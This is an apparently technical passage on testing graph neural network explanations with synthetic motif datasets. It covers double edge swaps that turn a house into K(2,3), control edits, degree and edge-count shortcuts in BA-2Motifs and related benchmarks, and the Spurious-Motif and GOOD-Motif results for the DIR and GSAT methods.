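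### Rewiring the house into K(2,3)

A double edge swap rewires a graph without changing any node's degree. The NetworkX function for this removes two edges, u–v and x–y, and adds u–x and v–y, so each of the four nodes loses one neighbour and gains another. If either new edge already exists, the function skips the swap and tries another pair of edges.

In the worked graph, the useful swap replaces s1–s2 and b1–b2 with s1–b2 and s2–b1. Each shoulder is then joined to r, b1 and b2, and the motif has no other edges. Mathematicians call this shape K(2,3) because it joins every node in a group of two to every node in a group of three.

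The degrees are the same as before, 3 for the shoulders, 2 for the bottom corners and 3 for r, counting its attaching edge, but the shape is different. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the nodes of one turns it into the other, and the University of New Mexico's *Degree Sequence* notes that connected graphs commonly share a list of degrees without being isomorphic. One way to prove that two graphs are not isomorphic is to count their triangles, as HKUST's *Graph Isomorphism Demonstration* does for a pair of eight-node graphs. The house has one triangle, r–s1–s2. K(2,3) has none, because every edge joins one group to the other, so a path can return to its starting node only after an even number of steps.

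The same argument rules out a five-node ring, so K(2,3) is neither a house nor a ring, and BA-2Motifs has no label for it. A two-class model will still output one of its two labels, and that output could reflect the missing triangle, the extra squares or the graph being unfamiliar.

The experimenter has to specify the edges to swap, since NetworkX's function picks them at random. The house contains six pairs of edges that share no node, and each pair can be reconnected in two ways. Eight of these twelve reconnections would duplicate an existing edge. Of the remaining four, three produce another house and one produces K(2,3). One random swap inside each motif would therefore leave about three quarters of the motifs as houses, and an experimenter who didn't check might conclude that the model ignores the motif.

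### Training on houses and K(2,3)

An experimenter can solve the labelling problem by training a new model with houses in one class and K(2,3) in the other. The rewired graph then has a known label and the same number of nodes, number of edges and degrees as its clean partner.

The dataset takes little work to build. The class in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.datasets.motif_generator.custom* accepts any NetworkX graph as a motif, and NetworkX's function for complete bipartite graphs can generate K(2,3). If the group of two comes first, its nodes are numbered 0 and 1, the same as the shoulders of PyTorch Geometric's house motif, and the two motifs differ by exactly the double edge swap above.

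Attaching each motif by a randomly chosen node, as PyTorch Geometric does, keeps node degrees balanced between the classes. In both shapes, two of the five nodes have degree 3, so the attaching edge joins a degree-3 node 40% of the time. A generator that always attached houses by a shoulder, which has degree 3, and K(2,3) by a degree-2 node would reintroduce a difference in degrees between the classes.

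Two layers of message passing can distinguish the shapes. The next table uses the earlier toy network. Every node starts at 1, and each layer adds the neighbours' values to the node's own. Node 4 has four neighbours, so its value after layer 1 is 5.

| Node | After layer 1, both graphs | After layer 2, house | After layer 2, K(2,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 4 | 4 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 17 | 4 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 17 |
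| s1 and s2 | 4 | 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 15 | 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14 |
| b1 and b2 | 3 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 |

Layer 1 records only each node's degree, so it gives identical values for the two graphs. At layer 2, the shoulders of the house have higher values than those of K(2,3) because they are connected to each other, while the shoulders of K(2,3) are connected only to the roof and the bottom corners. Each base node still has the same value in both graphs after two layers.

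Simply adding up these values would waste the difference, since the five motif nodes total 67 in both graphs. This is not a coincidence. With two such layers, the sum over the whole graph is

$$\sum_v (1 + d_v)^2$$

where $d_v$ is the degree of node $v$, and a double edge swap changes no degrees. The network needs a non-linear step before it pools. For example, it could subtract 14 from every value and replace negative results with zero, as the common ReLU function does. The motif nodes then contribute 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 in the house and 3 in K(2,3), while the base contributes the same amount to both.

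A GCN weights messages by degree, so it already separates the shapes after one layer, when each shoulder has a value of about 1.04 in the house and 1.08 in K(2,3). A network that averages over neighbours can never separate them without informative features.

These calculations compare two graphs with the same base. Across a dataset the bases vary, and a well-connected base node can also exceed any fixed threshold, so the trained model has to combine several such signals. Accuracy on graphs with new bases will show whether it does. High accuracy still wouldn't mean that the model represents a complete house, because detecting an edge between two degree-3 nodes could be enough. Since the classes are new, the experimenter can't use an existing model trained on BA-2Motifs.

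Because the degrees are equal, each layer 1 value in the toy network is the same in both runs, so copying one from the clean run to the corrupted run changes nothing. The earliest useful patch is at layer 2.

### Editing the motif in node classification

In Tree-Cycles, the edit must keep the node under study, so it has to act on edges. CF-GNNExplainer, a tool that searches for edits that change a node's predicted class, deletes edges around the node and leaves the node in place, as Prado-Romero and colleagues describe.

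Suppose a six-node cycle c1–c2–c3–c4–c5–c6–c1 is attached to the tree at c1, and the model classifies c4. Deleting any edge of the cycle leaves either one chain or two chains joined at c1. The correct label for c4 after the deletion is known, because Tree-Cycles has a class for nodes outside cycles.

The choice of edge matters because deleting c4–c5 reduces the degree of c4 itself, and the model could react to that without detecting a cycle. Deleting c1–c2 leaves c4 and both its neighbours with two edges each, so the nearest node whose degree changes is c2, two steps away. In a sum network without node features, layer 1 records a node's own degree, layer 2 adds its neighbours' degrees, and layer 3 adds those of nodes two steps away. Three layers are therefore enough for the cut to affect c4's vector, but two layers would leave it unchanged.

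Even then, the model may keep predicting "cycle" because c4 still has degree 2 after the cut, and nearly every degree-2 node in Tree-Cycles is part of a cycle. In a balanced binary tree, only the root has degree 2 before any motifs attach. The leaves have degree 1 and all other nodes have degree 3.

Results in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) suggest that deleting edges usually changes predictions only from cycle to tree. CF-GNNExplainer changed the predicted class of 38.7% of Tree-Cycles nodes, deleting one edge for each. About 41% of the dataset's nodes belong to cycles, so this result is consistent with deletion working on most cycle nodes but not on tree nodes. Prado-Romero and colleagues point out that deleting edges cannot give a tree a cycle. D4Explainer, which can also add edges, changed the prediction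 for every node.

Rewiring with a double edge swap is less useful here. The number of edges one must delete to leave a graph without cycles is

$$\text{edges} - \text{nodes} + \text{connected pieces}$$

A double edge swap preserves the number of edges and the number of nodes. If the graph starts connected, the swap therefore can't reduce the number of independent cycles, which equals edges minus nodes plus connected components. It can move or reshape a cycle, but it can't lower the count. For example, replacing c1–c2 and c4–c5 with c1–c5 and c2–c4 splits the six-node cycle into two triangles, one of them detached from the tree. Node c4 is still in a cycle, but not one that the recipe would plant, so its label is open to interpretation.

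In BA-Shapes, where labels depend on a node's position in the house, a double edge swap can change a node's correct label while preserving every degree. Suppose the house is attached to the base graph at s1. Replacing r–s1 and b1–b2 with r–b1 and s1–b2 produces another house in which b2 is the roof and r is a bottom corner, so the correct label for r changes from "top" to "bottom". If no noise edges touch r or b2, the new graph is the old one with these two nodes swapped, so it is no more out of distribution for the model than the original.

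This pair tests how the model represents a node's position in a house, but not how the model detects a house, because both graphs contain one. It also has a built-in check, because the model's output for r in the corrupted graph must equal its output for b2 in the clean graph.

### Control edits

When a prediction changes after an edit to the motif, the cause may be the edit itself rather than the damage to the motif. Villia and colleagues searched exhaustively for a small set of added or deleted edges that would flip the model's prediction on each BA-2Motifs graph they tested. A single edge was always enough. On average, 60% of these edits touched a motif node, so about 40% of the graphs flipped after a change entirely within the base. In the version with a third class for damaged motifs, 24% of the edits touched the motif.

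For comparison, 110 of the 300 possible pairs of nodes in a 25-node graph, or 37%, include a motif node. The successful edits therefore involved the motif disproportionately often in the original dataset, and the base disproportionately often in the three-class version. Each search stopped at its first success, so these figures don't measure how often a random edit to the base would flip a prediction. They are still a good reason to make the same kind of edit in the base and compare the results.

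Replacing base edges 2–7 and 3–9 with 2–9 and 3–7 gives a close match for the rewired graph. This swap preserves every node's degree and keeps the tree connected. In the toy network, it raises two nodes' layer 2 values by one and lowers two others by one, just as the change from house to K(2,3) does. All four nodes are at least four steps from the motif, so a three-layer network computes the same vectors for the house as before. The correct label is still "house", and the output of a model that relies on the motif should barely change.

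The other way of reconnecting those edges, 2–3 and 7–9, would create a triangle and cut off part of the tree. In a tree, one of the two reconnections always splits the graph. NetworkX has a second function, connected_double_edge_swap, that checks for this.

The swap from house to ring is harder to match with a control edit. Deleting s1–s2 leaves the graph connected, but deleting any edge of the base tree splits it. To match the change from ring to house, the control would add an edge to the base, which closes a new loop. For example, joining 9 to 13 creates the five-node ring 0–3–9–13–5, which is a second motif. The best available control is to detach a single leaf. This disturbs the graph more than the swap does, so if the prediction doesn't change, that is good evidence that the model doesn't react to just any missing edge, but a changed prediction is hard to interpret.

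Removal has a similar problem. Deleting five leaves from the base, such as 8, 12, 14, 16 and 17, removes as many nodes as deleting the house but leaves 21 edges instead of 19. No connected control can get closer to 19, because it still contains the house, which has two more edges than a tree of the same size.

Two further controls swap edges inside the motif in ways that produce another house. Replacing the walls s1–b1 and s2–b2 with s1–b2 and s2–b1 only exchanges the two bottom corners. The resulting graph is isomorphic to the original, so the model's output must be the same apart from rounding. Any larger difference indicates a bug in the editing code.

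Replacing r–s1 and b1–b2 with r–b1 and s1–b2 moves the roof, as in the BA-Shapes example. In the worked graph, r attaches the house to the base, so the house is now attached by a bottom corner. This edit changes as many edges as the K(2,3) edit, in the same part of the graph, and keeps every degree. The output of a model that detects houses should change for K(2,3) but not for the moved roof. The comparison is fair only if houses in the training graphs were attached at different nodes, because otherwise the new position would be unfamiliar to the model.

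| Edit | Same number of nodes? | Same number of edges? | Same degrees? | Still in one piece? | Label after the edit | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the house's nodes | No, 20 | No, 19 | No | Yes | None in BA-2Motifs | Delete five base leaves |
| Delete the house's edges | Yes | No, 20 | No | No, five pieces | None in BA-2Motifs | Detach four base leaves |
| Swap the house for a ring | Yes | No, 25 | No, both shoulders lose one | Yes | Ring | Detach one base leaf |
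| Rewire the house into K(2,3) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None in BA-2Motifs, but known if K(2,3) is a class | Double edge swap in the base, or move the roof |
| Cut a cycle in Tree-Cycles | Yes | No, one fewer | No, two nodes lose one | Yes | Not in a cycle | Cut the attaching edge, leaving the cycle whole |
| Move the roof in BA-Shapes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Top becomes bottom | Cross the walls |

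## Checking for cues left by the generator: edge counts, degrees and size

Swapping a house for a ring removes one edge from the graph, so a network can learn to classify BA-2Motifs graphs by counting edges. Edge count is then a cue, meaning a property outside the label rule that still predicts the label. If a network relies on a cue, an edit to the motif may change the prediction only because it also changes the cue. An experimenter can find many cues with simple arithmetic before training anything.

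### The arithmetic of average degree

A connected graph with $N$ nodes and $c$ independent cycles has $E = N - 1 + c$ edges, so its average degree is

$$\frac{2E}{N} = 2 + \frac{2(c-1)}{N}$$

A ring has one independent cycle, a house has two and a tree has none. A BA-2Motifs graph has 25 nodes and a tree as its base, so its average degree is exactly 2.00 with a ring and 2 + 2/25 = 2.08 with a house. Every graph in a class has the same average degree, so a threshold of 2.04 separates the two classes perfectly.

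The released data may contain a few exceptions. The recipe implies an average of 25.5 edges per graph, but Villia and colleagues list 25.49, and *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) lists 25.48. Over 1,000 graphs, the lower figure means about 20 missing edges. Even if each missing edge put a different graph on the wrong side of the threshold, the threshold would still classify 98% of the graphs correctly.

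The cue remains when a dataset has more motifs. Villia and colleagues' BA-4Motifs (unrelated to the similarly named dataset with two motifs per label) has four classes: rings, houses, four-node cliques and five-node cliques. These motifs have one, two, three and six independent cycles, respectively, so $E - N + 1$ distinguishes all four classes.

Edge count is a weaker cue in their three-class dataset, in which a third of the graphs have lost one motif edge. A damaged house and an intact ring both give a total of 25 edges. But a classifier that predicts "house" at 26 edges, "ring" at 25 and "damaged" at 24 would still score about 83%, because it errs only on damaged houses, which make up about a sixth of the dataset. The team's GCN scored 82%, so its accuracy is no evidence that it learned more than the edge count.

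### How a one-layer network reads the edge total

Suppose every node starts with the value 1, and the network is a graph isomorphism network (GIN), the sum-based design by Xu and colleagues. After one layer, node $v$ holds $f(1 + \varepsilon + d_v)$, where $d_v$ is its degree, $\varepsilon$ is a constant and $f$ is a small trained network. Sum pooling then gives

$$\sum_v f(1 + \varepsilon + d_v)$$

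This depends only on how many nodes have each degree, not on which nodes are connected, so the network can't recognise a house. But if $\varepsilon = 0$ and $f$ returns its input unchanged, the sum is $N + 2E$, which is 77 for a house graph and 75 for a ring graph, as in the toy network above.

The random base adds no noise to this signal, because its 20 nodes always contribute 20 + 38 + 1 = 59 however the tree grew, where the 1 comes from the attaching edge. The house contributes 18 and the ring 16. Mean pooling also separates the two, since it gives one plus the average degree, which is 3.08 with the house and 3.00 with the ring. Detecting the shape itself is harder, because the network's output must not depend on variation in the base.

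*GraphChef* (Müller, Faber and colleagues, 2024) starts from a GIN whose final classifier receives the sum of the node vectors from every layer. The edge total is therefore directly available to the classifier, regardless of the number of layers. This GIN scored 100% on BA-2Motifs, as would a classifier that only counted edges.

### Three networks with perfect accuracy

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, examined whether trained networks really use this cue. They used four datasets with two classes each:

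- **BA2Motif** is BA-2Motifs with the class numbers reversed, so that houses are class 1 and rings class 0.
- **BA2grid** has a three-by-three grid in class 1 and a plain BA graph in class 0.
- **GridHouse** has both a grid and a house in class 1, and only one of them in class 0.
- **HouseColors** has at least one green house in class 1 and at least one blue house in class 0. The node features give the colours. In the other three datasets the features are constant.

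They trained three kinds of network on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. Two of them, GIN and GC, were convolutional, meaning that each layer has its own trained weights. GC also uses separate weights for a node and its neighbours. The third, a graph echo state network (GESN), applies one layer recursively and keeps its internal weights at their initial values. The best network of each kind had an accuracy of 1 on the training, validation and test graphs of all four datasets.

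Fontanesi and colleagues then compared the average degrees of the two classes.

| Dataset | Average degree in class 0 | Average degree in class 1 | Does a threshold separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | 1.87 to 1.93 | 2.20 to 2.40 | Yes |
| BA2Motif | 2.00 | 2.08 | Yes |
| GridHouse | 2.06 to 2.30 | 2.34 to 2.50 | Yes |
| HouseColors | 2.03 to 2.35 | 2.03 to 2.35 | No |

The formula above accounts for these ranges if the bases are trees. A tree's average degree is always below 2, and adding a grid, which has four independent cycles, raises it to 2 + 6/$N$. The BA2grid values fit graphs of about 15 to 30 nodes, but average degree would separate the two classes at any size. In GridHouse, the cue works because the graphs are all of similar size. A grid and a house together give 2 + 10/$N$, so a class 1 graph with 40 nodes would average 2.25, less than a 20-node graph with only a grid.

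To find out which rule each network had learned, Fontanesi and colleagues used explanation methods that give every node an importance score. They compared the scores with two masks, one marking the motif and the other marking every node with a degree above 3, because such nodes pull the average degree up towards class 1. They measured agreement with each mask by its plausibility, the probability that a random node inside the mask scores higher than a random node outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

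The table gives both scores, with the motif mask first. Integrated gradients tracks how the output changes as the input features go from a blank baseline to their actual values. Class activation mapping (CAM) splits the output into a contribution from each node.

| Dataset | Method | GESN | GIN | GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | Integrated gradients | 0.808 → 1.0 | 0.863 → 1.0 | 0.904 → 0.952 |
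| BA2grid | CAM | 0.806 → 1.0 | 0.954 → 0.822 | 1.0 → 0.731 |
| BA2Motif | Integrated gradients | 0.776 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 0.412 | 0.893 → 0.958 |
| BA2Motif | CAM | 0.769 → 1.0 | 0.911 → 0.812 | 0.843 → 0.965 |
| GridHouse | Integrated gradients | 0.777 → 0.987 | 0.834 → 1.0 | 0.823 → 1.0 |
| GridHouse | CAM | 0.696 → 1.0 | 0.903 → 0.847 | 0.953 → 0.9 |
| HouseColors | Integrated gradients | 0.963 | 0.994 | 0.947 |
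| HouseColors | CAM | 0.994 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

They also tried GNNExplainer but dropped it as unreliable because its scores were often close to those of random importance values. HouseColors has only a motif score because average degree doesn't separate its classes. All three networks score at least 0.947 on it, which suggests they learned the intended rule when the shortcut was missing.

On the other three datasets, the GESN's scores rose from between 0.696 and 0.808 with the motif mask to between 0.987 and 1.0 with the degree mask, under both methods. The results for the convolutional networks are less clear, because the two methods give conflicting results. Under CAM, five of their six scores fell with the degree mask, as expected of networks that follow the motif. The GC's score on BA2grid, for example, fell from 1.0 to 0.731. Under integrated gradients, the GIN's score on BA2Motif fell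 from 1.0 to 0.412, which is below chance.

Under integrated gradients, however, the other five convolutional scores rose with the degree mask. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute this to the method, arguing that when the features are constant, the nodes with the most neighbours influence the output most, so gradients favour them. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the GC's CAM score on BA2Motif also rose, from 0.843 to 0.965. The results from both methods suggest that this network relied at least partly on degree.

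The masks can also overlap. The centre of a grid has degree 4, so it belongs to both masks, which helps explain how the GC could score 0.953 with one and 0.9 with the other on GridHouse. In the worked BA-2Motifs graph from the previous section, the only nodes with a degree above 3 are 0, 1 and 4, which are all in the base and keep the same degrees when a ring replaces the house. The degree mask therefore marks the nodes that contribute most to the average, but none of the nodes that differ between the classes. A score of 1.0 means that importance increases with degree, which is strong but indirect evidence that the network computes an average.

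A network may also leave an available cue unused. In *DT+GNN*, an earlier version of GraphChef, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) trained GNNs that they could convert into readable decision trees. On BA-2Motifs, the final tree predicted "house" if at least five nodes were in an internal state that marked house nodes, and "ring" otherwise.

### Degrees in BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid

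In node classification, the corresponding cue is the node's own degree. GraphChef tests this cue directly by using ordinary decision trees, with no message passing, to predict the labels with and without access to degrees.

| Dataset | Decision tree without degrees | Decision tree with degrees | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 43% | 86% | 97% |
| Tree-Cycles | 59% | 84% | 100% |
| Tree-Grid | 58% | 76% | 100% |
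| BA-2Motifs | 50% | 82% | 100% |

The figures in the first column match the share of the largest class, so those trees did no better than always guessing that class. Degrees made no difference on Infection and Negative, two other synthetic datasets in the same comparison, where the labels depend on paths from infected nodes and on the colours of neighbours.

The BA-Shapes result follows from the recipe. Of the 300 base nodes, 295 join the graph with five edges, and the five starting nodes nearly always collect that many. The nodes of a house have these degrees:

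| Node | Degree before noise | Number in the dataset | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 2 | 80 | Top |
| Upper corner that joins the base | 4 | 80 | Middle |
| Other upper corner | 3 | 80 | Middle |
| Bottom corners | 2 | 160 | Bottom |

Without noise edges, a rule that predicts "base" for a degree of 5 or more, "middle" for 3 or 4 and "bottom" for 2 misclassifies only the 80 roofs, so it is right for 620 of 700 nodes, or 89%. The noise edges lower its accuracy by roughly two points, so the measured 86% is about what this rule should achieve.

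The missing step needs only the neighbours' degrees. Müller and colleagues' DT+GNN first finds nodes with a degree of at most 3, then adds the upper corners that join the houses to the base. It labels house nodes with more than two neighbours as "middle". To tell a roof from a bottom corner, it checks for a neighbour of degree 2, which each bottom corner has and the roof lacks. This reaches about 99% accuracy without checking that the five nodes form a house. If the house were rewired into K(2,3), the same rule would label both bottom corners as roofs, because each would lose its degree-2 neighbour.

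In Tree-Cycles, five of the six nodes in a cycle have degree 2 if one edge attaches the cycle to the tree, while tree nodes mostly have degree 1 or 3. The main exceptions are leaves with a cycle attached, which have degree 2. With 60 cycles, about half of them on leaves, predicting "cycle" for every degree-2 node misses the 60 cycle nodes that attach to the tree and wrongly includes about 30 leaves, so it is right for about 90% of the 871 nodes. The code adds a second attaching edge to many cycles, which lowers this to about 85%, close to the measured 84%.

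DT+GNN closes this gap by also checking for neighbours of degree 2. It makes its final prediction from the second layer, where a node has information from at most two steps away. In a six-node cycle, the opposite node is three steps away, so no node has information about the whole cycle. The model would be unable to distinguish the cycle from the middle of a long open chain.

Tree-Grid has a similar cue in the corners of each grid, which have degree 2. DT+GNN finds the corners first, then their neighbours, then the remaining nodes. Noise edges could disrupt this, but Müller and colleagues' copy contains few. They list 3,130 directed edges, which fits 1% noise rather than the 10% in Luo and colleagues' version.

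### Why Tree-Infinity was proposed

Tree-Cycles also has a graph-classification version, where a model must distinguish plain trees from trees with cycles. The cue here is even simpler, because a tree has fewer edges than nodes, while a connected graph with a cycle has at least as many edges as nodes. Prado-Romero and colleagues report that models trained on this task learn to count nodes and check for a cycle. Tree-Infinity was meant to overcome this by attaching a shape like an infinity symbol instead of a cycle.

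GRETEL, a software framework for testing counterfactual explanations, describes Tree-Infinity as following the approach of Tree-Cycles, with the infinity shape in place of the cycles. If the other class still consists of plain trees, a model can still succeed by checking for any cycle. The infinity shape's two loops make the cue stronger because they give the graph one more edge than it has nodes. To make the model recognise the shape, the other class would need a motif that also has two loops, such as two separate rings.

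### Crossing the motif with the edge total

A more general remedy is to vary the motif and the edge total independently, so that each motif appears with each total. With 25 nodes, a house or a ring, and up to two extra edges in the base, the possible combinations are:

| Motif | 25 edges | 26 edges | 27 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Tree base | One extra base edge | Two extra base edges |
| House | Impossible | Tree base | One extra base edge |

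No connected graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges can contain a house. A house has five nodes and six edges. The other 20 nodes can be added one at a time, each joined to the part already built by at least one new edge, so the finished graph has at least 6 + 20 = 26 edges. Equivalently, a connected graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges has only one independent cycle, and a house has two.

Splitting the graph into two pieces would fill the empty cell, but the split would reveal the class and stop messages from passing between the pieces. Removing a base node would also fill it, but would make graph size a cue.

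For a model already trained on BA-2Motifs, the informative case is the ring graph with 26 edges. In the worked graph, joining leaf nodes 8 and 17 brings the total to 26 and closes a triangle with node 0. A network that counts edges should then predict "house", while one that detects either motif should still predict "ring".

For a new training set, the columns with 26 and 27 edges give a complete two-by-two design. The total edge count no longer predicts the label, but the number of base edges now does. House graphs have 19 or 20 base edges and ring graphs have 20 or 21, so a classifier given only the base could reach 75% accuracy. Some difference in edge counts is unavoidable because the total is the sum of the base edges, the motif edges and the attaching edge. If the two motifs differ by one edge, either the base or the total must differ between the classes on average.

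The experimenter can still make the cue weak. Suppose every base, in both classes, receives between 0 and $k-1$ extra edges with equal probability. The base then carries no information about the label, and the best classifier that uses only the total scores

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2k}$$

With $k = 10$, that is 55%. The drawback is that the base can have up to nine loops of its own, any of which could be an accidental motif.

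Motifs with equal numbers of edges avoid the conflict. A five-node infinity shape (two triangles that share a node) has six edges like the house, but its centre has degree 4, so the degrees still differ. K(2,3) matches the house in both edges and degrees. It is also a better choice than a ring for clean and corrupted pairs, because keeping the total number of edges constant between a house and a ring requires a second edit in the base, so the pair differs in two places.

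### A check to run before training

The following check needs only the generated graphs and their masks:

1. For each graph, record the number of nodes, edges and connected pieces, the average degree, and the number of nodes of each degree.
2. Compare the minimum and maximum of each quantity in the two classes. If the ranges don't overlap, one threshold gives the label away.
3. Hide the motif by deleting its nodes and their edges, then recompute the quantities. Fit a simple classifier to some of the graphs and test it on the others.
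4. Restore the motif and repeat the fit on the whole graphs.
5. Shuffle the labels and refit several times to see how much accuracy varies by luck. With 200 test graphs and two equal classes, random guessing scores between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time.

| Motif hidden | Motif included | Meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Chance | Counts and degrees don't reveal the label | Go ahead with training |
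| Chance | Above chance | The motifs differ in edges, degrees or size, as in BA-2Motifs | Match the motifs, or treat the cue as a possible mechanism |
| Above chance | Above chance | The base reveals the label, and the motif may add to it | Correct the generator, then repeat the check |
| Above chance | Chance | The base compensates for the motif, as in the two-by-two design | Match the motifs, or widen the range of extra edges |

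Some datasets tie the base graph to the label on purpose, but the base can also reveal the label by accident, for instance if the two classes come from separate generator calls with different settings.

The choice of classifier matters. GraphChef's decision tree scored only 82% on BA-2Motifs, although a threshold on average degree should be nearly perfect. This is probably because its inputs were counts of the nodes with each degree. The edge total is half the sum of those counts, each multiplied by its degree, and a decision tree that tests one count at a time can't easily compute that sum. Logistic regression can, because it uses a weighted sum. It is safest to try both classifiers and include the edge total as a separate input.

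A one-layer GNN with constant features and sum pooling is a useful extra test because it can use only node degrees. If it matches a deeper network's accuracy, that accuracy is no evidence that the deeper network recognises a shape.

In node classification, the motif's nodes are among the examples, so hiding them would remove whole classes. The experimenter should instead compare a classifier given each node's degree with one that always predicts the largest class, then add the neighbours' degrees to the inputs. In BA-Shapes, using each node's degree raises accuracy from 43% to 86%, and DT+GNN's rules show that the neighbours' degrees account for nearly all the rest.

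## Datasets that tie the base graph to the label on purpose

Two synthetic benchmarks, Spurious-Motif and GOOD-Motif, deliberately correlate the base graph with the label. In the training graphs, each motif usually appears on one type of base, so a network can predict the label from the base without recognising the motif. In the test graphs, this correlation is weaker or absent. An experimenter knows that the motif determines the label and that the base is a shortcut, and can edit either one.

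### The Spurious-Motif recipe

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, generated 18,000 graphs, each with one base and one motif. The base is a tree, a ladder (two parallel rows of nodes joined by rungs) or a wheel. The motif is one of three small shapes, called a cycle, a house and a crane. The motif alone determines the label, so there are three classes.

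For each training graph, the generator picks one of the three motifs with equal probability. It then picks a base $S$ with probability

$$P(S) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } S \text{ is the motif's usual base} \\ \frac{1-b}{2} & \text{for each of the other two bases} \end{cases}$$

The bias $b$ controls how strongly the base is tied to the label. At $b = 1/3$, all three bases are equally likely, so the base carries no information about the label. Most experiments use 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In the test set, the generator pairs motifs and bases at random.

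The base predicts the label in training only because the choice of motif influences both. Once the motif is known, the base gives no further information about the label. Replacing the base by hand therefore leaves the correct label unchanged, however high the bias.

Wu and colleagues number the bases in two different orders. In one, the ladder is the usual base for houses, but their opening figure and an appendix use the tree. The examples below follow the appendix, which pairs house with tree, cycle with ladder and crane with wheel. Counting the combinations in the released data before using it would show which pairing it follows.

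### What a bias of 0.9 means in numbers

The training set has 9,000 graphs, so at $b = 0.9$ the expected counts are:

| Motif | On a tree | On a ladder | On a wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 2,700 | 150 | 150 |
| Cycle | 150 | 2,700 | 150 |
| Crane | 150 | 150 | 2,700 |

A classifier that predicts "house" for every tree, "cycle" for every ladder and "crane" for every wheel is right for 8,100 of the 9,000 training graphs, or 90%. The 6,000 test graphs contain about 667 of each combination, so it is right for about 2,000 of them, or one third. In general, it scores $b$ in training and one third in testing. A classifier that recognises the motif scores 100% in both, but only the 900 crossed graphs, those with an unusual base, favour it over the first classifier during training.

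The bases are also easier to tell apart than the motifs. A balanced binary tree of 15 nodes has 14 edges, a ladder of 16 nodes has 22 and a wheel of 15 nodes has 28, so a network could identify the base from the average degree alone. Among the motifs, a house has just one more edge than a five-node ring.

### Separating the base from the size in GOOD-Motif

Spurious-Motif also changes graph size between training and testing. Wu and colleagues added large bases to the test set, so its graphs average 88.7 nodes, compared with 25.4 in training. Their network used mean pooling, which gives a motif less weight in a larger graph. A house makes up about 20% of the nodes in an average training graph but less than 6% in an average test graph. A low test score could therefore come from the missing link between base and label, the larger graphs, or both.

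Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) separated these causes in *GOOD*. GOOD-Motif has the same three motifs and adds two bases, a star and a path. Some versions change the type of base and others change its size, and either change can be a covariate shift or a concept shift. In a covariate shift, the test graphs have a base type or size that never occurred in training. In a concept shift, the base type or size predicts the label in training but not in testing.

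For the concept shift in base type, the training data fall into three groups, where each motif appears on its usual base 99%, 97% or 95% of the time. The usual pairs here are a house on a wheel, a cycle on a tree and a crane on a ladder. If the groups are equally large, a classifier that uses only the base classifies 97% of training graphs and one third of test graphs correctly.

The table shows the accuracy of a GIN (the sum-based network described earlier) after standard training, and of DIR, Wu and colleagues' method for avoiding shortcuts.

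| Change in the test graphs | Standard training, before the change | Standard training, after | DIR, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen base (path) | 92.60% | 68.66% | 61.50% |
| Base no longer predicts the label | 92.02% | 81.44% | 72.14% |
| Larger graphs than in training | 92.28% | 51.74% | 50.41% |
| Size no longer predicts the label | 91.73% | 70.75% | 56.28% |

The GIN trained with a link of about 97% between base graph and label still scored 81.44% when that link was removed. A classifier using only the base would have scored about 33%, so the GIN must have used the motif for many of its predictions. Its accuracy fell much further on larger graphs, even though their bases had no link to the label.

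Accuracy before the change was about 92% everywhere, and 92.09% in a version with no shift. That is lower than the 97% achievable from the base alone in the second row, so something else, such as label noise, may limit the scores. An experimenter should compare each clean graph's label with its motif before using the graph in a pair.

### How the scores changed as the bias rose

DIR tries to make a network rely on a part of the graph that predicts the label whatever surrounds it. It works in four steps:

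1. One GNN scores every edge and keeps the highest-scoring quarter as the "rationale".
2. The method combines each rationale's prediction with predictions from the leftover parts of other graphs.
3. Training minimises the average loss over these combinations, plus a penalty if the loss varies between them:

$$\mathbb{E}_s[R_s] + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_s(R_s)$$

4. At test time, the network predicts from the rationale alone.

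Here $R_s$ is the loss when the leftover part is $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The second step resembles swapping the base, but the network determines where to divide the graph and may put some of the base in the rationale.

Miao, Liu and Li (2022) introduced GSAT in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. GSAT gives each edge a probability of being kept and drops edges at random during training. A penalty pulls these probabilities towards a preset value, usually 0.7. An edge's probability approaches 1 only if keeping the edge helps the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

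The table below gives test accuracy on Spurious-Motif. PNA is a GNN design that combines several ways of aggregating neighbours.

| Network | Training | Balanced | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' network | Standard | 42.99% | 39.69% | 38.93% | 33.61% |
| Wu and colleagues' network | DIR | 47.03% | 45.50% | 43.36% | 39.87% |
| Wu and colleagues' network | GSAT | – | 53.27% | 56.50% | 53.11% |
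| GIN | Standard | – | 39.87% | 39.04% | 38.57% |
| GIN | GSAT | – | 52.74% | 49.12% | 44.22% |
| PNA | Standard | – | 68.15% | 66.35% | 61.40% |
| PNA | GSAT, from scratch | – | 68.74% | 64.38% | 57.01% |
| PNA | GSAT, fine-tuning a trained network | – | 69.72% | 67.31% | 61.49% |
| PNA | Self-reflection with fine-tuning (2026) | – | 69.16% | 69.81% | 59.44% |

The first row fits the idea that a higher bias makes a network rely more on the base graph. But standard training reached only 42.99% accuracy even on balanced data, where there was no shortcut to learn, and raising the bias to 0.9 lowered accuracy by nine points. Given the GOOD-Motif results, the larger test graphs probably account for much of the low baseline.

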